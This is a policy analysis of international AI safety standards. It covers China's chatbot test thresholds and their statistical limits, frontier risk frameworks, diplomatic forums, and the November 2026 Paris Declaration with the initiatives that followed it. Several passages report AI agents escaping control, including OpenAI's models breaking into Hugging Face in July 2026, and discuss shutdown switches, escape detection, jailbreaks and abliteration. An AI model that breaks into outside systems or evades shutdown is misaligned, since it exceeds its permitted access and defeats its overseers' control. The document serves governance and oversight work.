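The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
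| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample, no size given | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions graded by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in both |
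| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A company that wants to launch a homework assistant first needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums total 1,130 questions, and the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. It must update the bank at least once a month. The 90% pass mark applies to the model's answers before any filter removes bad ones.

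The company also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each to test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains legitimate questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnicity and gender. A model that refused every sensitive question would do well on the first bank but fail on the second.

The 90% pass mark for answers and the 5% limit for data sources are requirements in the main text, while the sizes of the question banks and samples, the refusal rates and the pass marks for filtered data come from an appendix labelled "for reference". The main text's only requirement on refusals is that the service refuse obviously extreme or manipulative questions and answer all others.

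### What a pass establishes

A fixed pass mark gives a regulator a clear reason to reject a service. It also stops a company from raising its own threshold two days before a release, as it could under California's SB 53. The Seoul commitments, the EU's code and Singapore's proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 contain no pass marks, so they offer neither advantage.

But a pass is weaker evidence than the figures suggest. The standard sets the number of questions and the subjects they cover, not the questions themselves, so two companies could both score 92% even if one used harder questions. A model could also pass by chance. If it would answer 89% of such questions acceptably, it has about a one in six chance of reaching 90% on a random sample of 1,000.

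An average can also hide a serious weakness. If 20 of the 500 questions in the refusal bank concern terrorism, a sample of 300 will include about 12 of them. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would score 96% and pass.

Pass marks like these would be far too low for the most severe risks, though a 5% failure rate may be tolerable for insulting remarks about a region. If a model refused 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and each attempt were independent, someone who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

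China's success in agreeing on numbers applies only partly to frontier safety. A government can declare certain content forbidden, and a grader can usually tell from one answer whether a model has produced it. But to set a threshold for a dangerous capability, a committee has to estimate what people could do with the model that they couldn't do without it. Enforcement is uncertain even for the existing standard, and CSET doubts how far China can enforce its stricter measures given the fierce competition and rapid model releases in its AI industry.

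### Frontier risks

The February 2024 document told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The final standard's list of 31 risks does not include these abilities, although a grader could reject an answer about weapons because it threatens national security.

TC260 deals with such dangers in a separate, non-binding text, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it publishes with the national computer emergency response team. Version 2.0, from September 2025, covers the spread of weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI. It proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The Carnegie Endowment found that this version went deeper than the first on catastrophic risks and on open-source models, which Chinese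 developers release in large numbers. In China Daily, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on keeping AI under human control a "major leap".

TC260 had followed version 2.0 with version 3.0 by 23 September 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Earlier that month, the newsletter reported that China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and AI-assisted biology.

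*Frontier Safety Policies* proposes using model registration to turn these concerns into binding requirements. The paper reviews Chinese rules alongside the EU's code and American state laws, then compares company safety frameworks with the four phases of China's emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. It concludes that the frameworks fit the first two phases. Regulators could refuse to register a model unless its developer had such a framework and the model had passed tests for dangerous capabilities. The proposal is a policy argument, not evidence that the tests would work. Still, China would have to build less than most countries to adopt it, because it already has a registry that can keep a model off the market.

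### What Chinese developers have promised and published

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with red teams. An updated version in July 2025 added a commitment on the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. Like the Seoul commitments, these pledges set no common threshold.

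Chinese AI companies have published little about their safety practices. None of the 12 developers with safety frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is Chinese. *Frontier Safety Policies* cites a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the results. MiniMax and 01.AI never published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. Both helped draft GB/T 45654-2025, which a regulator was going to use, so they evidently had staff who could work on safety documents.

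Some AI companies outside China also have weak safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, as well as to China's DeepSeek.

China's most detailed framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI published in July 2025 as a model for developers to adopt. They released version 2.0 a year later. The framework sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for stronger protection, and "red lines", which can stop a model's development or release. One red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". This wording doesn't specify how far the barriers must fall, just as the American phrase "meaningful uplift" doesn't specify how much uplift is meaningful.

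The laboratory also tests models against its framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an updated round of tests in five areas of frontier risk. According to a comparison cited in *Frontier Safety Policies*, the laboratory's methods were becoming more like those used in the United States and Britain.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, tested 15 models that write code and graded them by risk level. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. One concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. But according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT reported most of the results anonymously,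 so a company choosing a coding model couldn't identify the two rated high-risk.

### Inside some forums and outside others

| Forum | China's part |
|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed the declaration but not the statement on testing |
| Seoul, 2024 | Attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement on thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025, and New Delhi, 2026 | Endorsed both texts |
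| SC 42 | Voting member; its experts help lead and draft standards |
| ITU and the UN | Member of both; sponsored the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building |
| The Network | Not a member |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Did not sign |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founding member and host |

China takes part in nearly every forum open to all countries, but it does not belong to the one group whose members test models together. It has built a partial counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 and convened the meeting that updated the Chinese companies' safety commitments.

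China's newest channel is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founders, and reports that the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony. WAICO will be based in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", which is too general an aim to test a model against. If it later writes standards, they will be subject to the same openness test in trade law as the Network's guidance.

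Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) summarizes an expert dialogue held a week after the signing. It notes that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, and describes the organization as more of "an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Some of the experts thought China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

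The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026. Some of the experts feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would encourage governments to think of themselves as belonging to two blocs. That hasn't fully happened, since Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. Neither group has yet produced a way to test a model, so joining both has no technical disadvantage for a country.

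### Common standards or separate tests

One argument for working through ISO and IEC is that AI models cross borders even when governments are on poor terms. A hospital in Brazil can download a Chinese model and run it beside an American one. If each comes with a test report from its home country, the hospital cannot compare them unless the two laboratories used similar methods. China and the United States already vote in SC 42, and as WTO members they have to consider its standards when they write product rules.

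The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, makes a similar case in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The report notes that the same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the benchmark and how testers define the risk. It recommends that countries start by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and only gradually explore accepting one another's results. Contributors included the Chinese developer MiniMax, Britain's national standards body and SaferAI, which graded the Seoul frameworks, so Chinese and Western organisations can evidently work on the same text.

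The report also assessed how prepared 24 countries were, using 130 yes-or-no questions answered from public documents. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards. Fewer than 40% had them for red teaming and system-level tests, and fewer than 30% for recognising one another's certificates and enforcing decisions across borders. The figures reflect only what governments have made public, since a missing document counted as a "no", and they don't measure how well the arrangements work. They still suggest that most countries would find it easier to agree on a common standard than to check compliance with it.

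The opposing argument is that the most important tests must stay secret because their questions and results could help an attacker. A government that tests a rival's model may also learn things it wants to keep to itself. The American order of June 2026 classified the process for designating its most sensitive models. American and Chinese developers have become military suppliers or are suspected of it. The Future of Life Institute reports that leading American companies have dropped earlier bans on military use, and that the US government alleges military ties at Chinese firms, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) deny.

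The two governments also mean different things by safety. The first risk on China's list is incitement to subvert state power, and no American or European regulator would fail a chatbot on that ground. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The drafters' English title for GB/T 45654-2025 uses "security", while CSET's translators mostly chose "safety".

The security argument is convincing for the content of tests but not for the method. ISO and IEC could standardise how many questions a test needs, how testers choose them, how they measure disagreement between graders and what they report, while each country kept its own questions secret. Much of GB/T 45654-2025 could be kept in such a standard, because its sampling rules and paired tests of refusals would work just as well with a different list of forbidden content. A shared method wouldn't let the United States verify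 a Chinese biological test, but it would let each country understand what the other claimed to have measured.

Standards for AI agents will probably be the first test of whether the United States and China can manage this. CAISI already has its initiative on agent standards, and China's internet regulator published its own policy on standardising the use of agents in May 2026. Brookings warns in its summary that countries may split over these standards. If they do, a company whose agent books travel or moves money in both markets will have to build in two sets of permissions and test each separately.

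## The Paris Declaration of November 2026 and the calls for a global framework

The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, also published as the Paris Call, was agreed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers took part in person or by video. The United States and China did not join the declaration. The text returns to the testing of frontier models, which the Paris summit of February 2025 had largely dropped.

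### Clause by clause

Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text. None of its commitments has a deadline.

| Commitment | Body named | What anyone could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management, supported by "common technical standards" | The Network, which "can play" a role | Nothing yet |
| Non-sensitive test findings published in a standardised format | None | Whether findings appear, once a format exists |
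| Public shared repository of tools and results | None | Whether it exists |
| Compliance with safety standards | "Competent national authorities", not identified | Whatever those authorities set |
| Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | None; evaluators must be "qualified" | Very little, since no body decides what is appropriate |
| Mechanisms to shut models down | None | Whether a mechanism exists, but not how well it must work |
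| Incident alerts | None | Nothing yet |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | None; governments must offer them | Whether a channel exists |

The common framework would cover loss of control and misuse in areas such as cyberattack and biological weapons. Ministers in Seoul had the same dangers in mind when they set out to find thresholds for severe risk, but the Paris text doesn't mention thresholds.

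The standardised format could be the most useful item on the list. In the safety institutes' first joint exercise, one model got three different scores on the same reading test because the institutes had prompted it differently. If every evaluator had to state the prompt, the number of attempts and the settings, readers could see why such scores differ. But in February the Network's members had listed the flexibility of report templates as an open question, so the signatories promised a format before the specialists had agreed on one. The text also refers to "our evaluations" without specifying whether these include a company's internal tests, and each signatory can decide which findings are too sensitive to publish.

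The repository could hold red-teaming protocols and stress-test results. Some of that material would help attackers as much as testers, which is why Canada's institute argued in July for withholding successful jailbreaks. The declaration doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding what the repository will include.

The declaration is inconsistent on independent evaluation. One sentence commits all the signatories to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". A later sentence commits developers to support outside evaluation only where it is appropriate and proportionate, and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has always shown evaluators very little could cite the later sentence to justify continuing to do so. The EU's code of practice is stricter because it allows a company to exclude outside evaluators only for one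 of two specific reasons. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed both texts, so the declaration adds nothing to their commitments on this point, at least in Europe.

Developers also commit to "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting their models down, even while a model is still in training or only the company's own staff are using it. This responds directly to the events of the summer, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, writes in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that the incident lasted from 9 to 13 July. If OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, as California alleges, a switch that stopped every agent within a minute would not have helped much, because nobody at OpenAI would have known there was anything to stop. A useful test would measure both how long a developer takes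 to notice an escape and how long it takes to end it. An evaluator could do this by simulating an escape.

The commitment covers only operations "within their control", which excludes copies of a model that others have downloaded. The declaration acknowledges the danger of "abliteration", altering an open model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but does not commit anyone to a particular safeguard against it.

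The passage on incidents is the vaguest. It calls rapid alert systems essential, but the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The EU's code and the American state laws at least set reporting deadlines.

### Who would set the standards

The commitment that sounds toughest is "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have written or "recognized". It requires nothing of companies unless such an authority has written or recognised a standard.

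The EU has the most detailed rules, and its AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises frontier models there. France, Finland and the Netherlands signed the declaration, but the EU did not appear on the Dutch list. Britain has not passed its planned law on the most powerful models. The American government did not sign, and NIST is not a regulator. The promise of strict compliance therefore adds little to the law for now.

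It could add more later because of the word "recognized". An authority could recognise ISO/IEC 42119-8 once it is finished, or the Network's guidance for evaluators, instead of writing its own standard, and the companies would already have promised to follow whichever it recognised. Their promise would still be voluntary, but much easier to check than anything in the current text.

The declaration gives the Network no task, money or date. It only recognises that existing networks, citing this one as an example, can help make methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". That is a lot to expect from the Network's ten members, since most have never tested a model for a country outside the group. The declaration also calls for common technical standards but does not mention ISO, IEC or any other standards body. Like the four summits before it, the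 Paris meeting left others to start drafting them.

### The signatories

The number of signatories varies by source and date. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies listed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. There are also four civil society organisations, including SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

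A day later, the Dutch page listed nine governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, but only nine companies, as Sakana AI was no longer listed. According to the Canadian page, the text was still open to endorsement, which explains the new governments but not the missing company. By 20 November, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 17 states and ten developers.

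The wording differs too. The Canadian version describes an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management", and the Dutch version adds "verification" to that list. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, already includes the word, so it did not originate with the Dutch. Canada may have posted an earlier draft. Verification normally means checking that others keep their promises, so it would matter a great deal in a commitment, but it appears only in the introduction and nothing later in the text provides for it.

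Five of the ten companies had also signed the Seoul commitments. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the White House Accord, so three overlapping groups of companies have made different sets of promises.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Google and Meta among those that didn't sign. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but his government probably objected to the declaration's preference for oversight by public authorities, since its technology adviser had rejected "global governance of AI" in February. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code in 2025 because it went beyond the law, and an open-ended promise to follow whatever standards authorities recognise would raise the same objection. That explanation doesn't fit Google, which signed the EU code. A general dislike of voluntary pledges doesn't explain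 either company's absence, because both had signed the Accord six weeks earlier.

### Does it lack teeth?

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, criticised the declaration for lacking effective means of enforcement. The Paris non-profit favours international "red lines", limits that no AI developer may cross, and helped launch an appeal for them in 2025. CeSIA (2025) argued then that separate national efforts would not be enough to manage a technology without borders. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*, the appeal called for any agreement to include a list of prohibitions, "robust, auditable verification mechanisms" and an independent body to oversee it. It left governments to decide what to prohibit.

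The Paris text has none of the three. Almost every commitment lacks a date or a measure, so it would be hard to accuse a signatory that did nothing for a year of breaking the declaration.

Macron answered in a post after the meeting that everyone had made commitments on three priorities. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists them as independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. He said that each participant's commitment would guarantee safety. This overstates the declaration, which makes independent assessment conditional and contains no commitments from the American government's participants.

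The declaration has a better defence than the one Macron gave. SaferAI, which had graded the companies' Seoul frameworks harshly, signed it, so at least one demanding critic of voluntary pledges thought this one was worth having. The reporting format and the repository are also small enough for the signatories to produce within a year, and outsiders could easily check whether they had. CeSIA's criticism of the current text is right, and it will apply to the signatories as well if the format and the repository still don't exist by the end of 2027.

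### Five other routes

The declaration was one of six international initiatives in under three months. They overlap heavily in membership and aims but differ in where technical standards would come from.

| Initiative | Date in 2026 | Source of technical standards |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September | Governments and regional organisations, and possibly a new international institution |
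| UN Security Council meeting | 23 September | Left to later work |
| Paris Declaration | 9 November | National authorities, with help from the Network |
| Bridgetown summit | 23 November | A UN framework that countries adapt |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed 30 November | Not yet assigned |
| Dumfries House Principles | Early December | No role for standards |

**The Security Council.** France held the Council's presidency in September and called the meeting because of the summer's incidents. Barrot summoned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. He describes the meeting as the first step in an international effort at regulation that will take time but is irreversible. Unlike the other forums, the Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member. However, the United States and China can each veto those decisions, and the Council's 15 diplomats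 are poorly placed to settle technical details such as how many attempts a hacking test needs. The Council is better suited to an emergency, such as a government refusing to help contain an escaped model.

The first of three points in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing". This is odd, since a company can't make testing mandatory for its competitors. The second point asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents.

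The third proposal, the most ambitious of the autumn, is that UN members should "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the institution as a possible international oversight body.

Civil aviation has had an institution of this type since the 1940s. Governments adopt safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, and a country that doesn't follow one has to tell the others how its rules differ. The organization also audits how well countries supervise their airlines. An AI equivalent could make a standard much harder to ignore than ISO and IEC can. But it couldn't call states together over a threshold until governments agreed on thresholds, which they have failed to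 do since Seoul. The Call does not suggest who should choose the thresholds.

The first signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed. The United States, China, France and Britain were not among the first to sign. A new institution could start without the United States and China, but it would have little to verify because those two countries build most frontier models.

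King Charles III invited AI companies and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and two months of negotiation followed. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on British-American relations, drafted the ten Dumfries House Principles. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The companies promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control. The principles also cover fairness, human dignity and environmental protection.

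LaCasse finds it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Even if they did, they would be hard to enforce, because "honest by design" could describe a model that gives a false answer once in 50 questions or once in 5,000. Google's signature is notable because the company accepted a promise of human control in the King's text a month after it did not sign Macron's, which has more specific commitments and a role for public authorities.

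Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed using the presidency to agree a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) had already reported, on the evening of the Paris meeting, that Britain wanted to take international "normes" on AI to the G20. The French word can mean either general rules or technical standards, and Burnham's four subjects could lead to either.

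The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but their membership also limits what it can agree. All G20 members endorsed the US-backed text against new AI regulators earlier in 2026, so a compact that set up an international institution would contradict it. A compact could ask ISO and IEC to finish a standard for independent checks without contradicting that text. Such a compact would be the first of these summit texts to give a standards body a specific task, and both countries could help draft the standard through SC 42.

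### Bridgetown and the one-year deadline

The UN and the government of Barbados held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown to discuss Secretary-General António Guterres's proposal for a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes Gill as saying of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own systems for AI safety. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. They left military uses of AI off the agenda and planned no negotiated outcome.

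The case for starting with national capacity is strong, because a test standard is of little use to a government with nobody to run the test. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six. But the summit's main message, as the Finnish transport ministry summarised it in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*, was only that AI should be human-centric and well governed, with its benefits more evenly shared.

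On the day of the summit, Guterres asked states to create the framework within a year, as Euronews' *Guterres presse les Etats de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026) reported. Of the six initiatives, only this one sets a deadline for a worldwide text. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to it.

The most detailed suggestion for what the framework could contain comes from Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay (2026), who led the safety discussions at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* proposes a "common reference baseline" made from existing texts: the Seoul commitments, the G7's code of conduct, the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's recommendation on ethics, and the ISO and NIST standards that engineers use. They also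 want a trust fund to pay for poorer countries to take part, and small trials in which several countries' regulators test rules together.

This would save time and avoid a seventh set of principles. It would also give technical standards a definite place, as the part of the baseline that engineers follow. But Bogantes Zamora and Finlay also want independent tests of every new system against "agreed thresholds". None of the texts on their list contains a common threshold for severe risk, so a baseline compiled from them would not have one either.

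The UN's calendar leaves governments little time to reach agreement. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the second Global Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must get governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the UN's Global Digital Compact in September. After the first Dialogue, the chairs reported that countries still disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutional form of AI governance.

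Guterres's deadline falls two months after that review. ISO typically allows 18 to 36 months for a Technical Specification, so a committee that started work on a new one in January 2027 would probably miss the deadline. The framework could then refer only to standards that already exist or are well advanced, such as ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers chatbots but not the agents whose escapes prompted most of these meetings.
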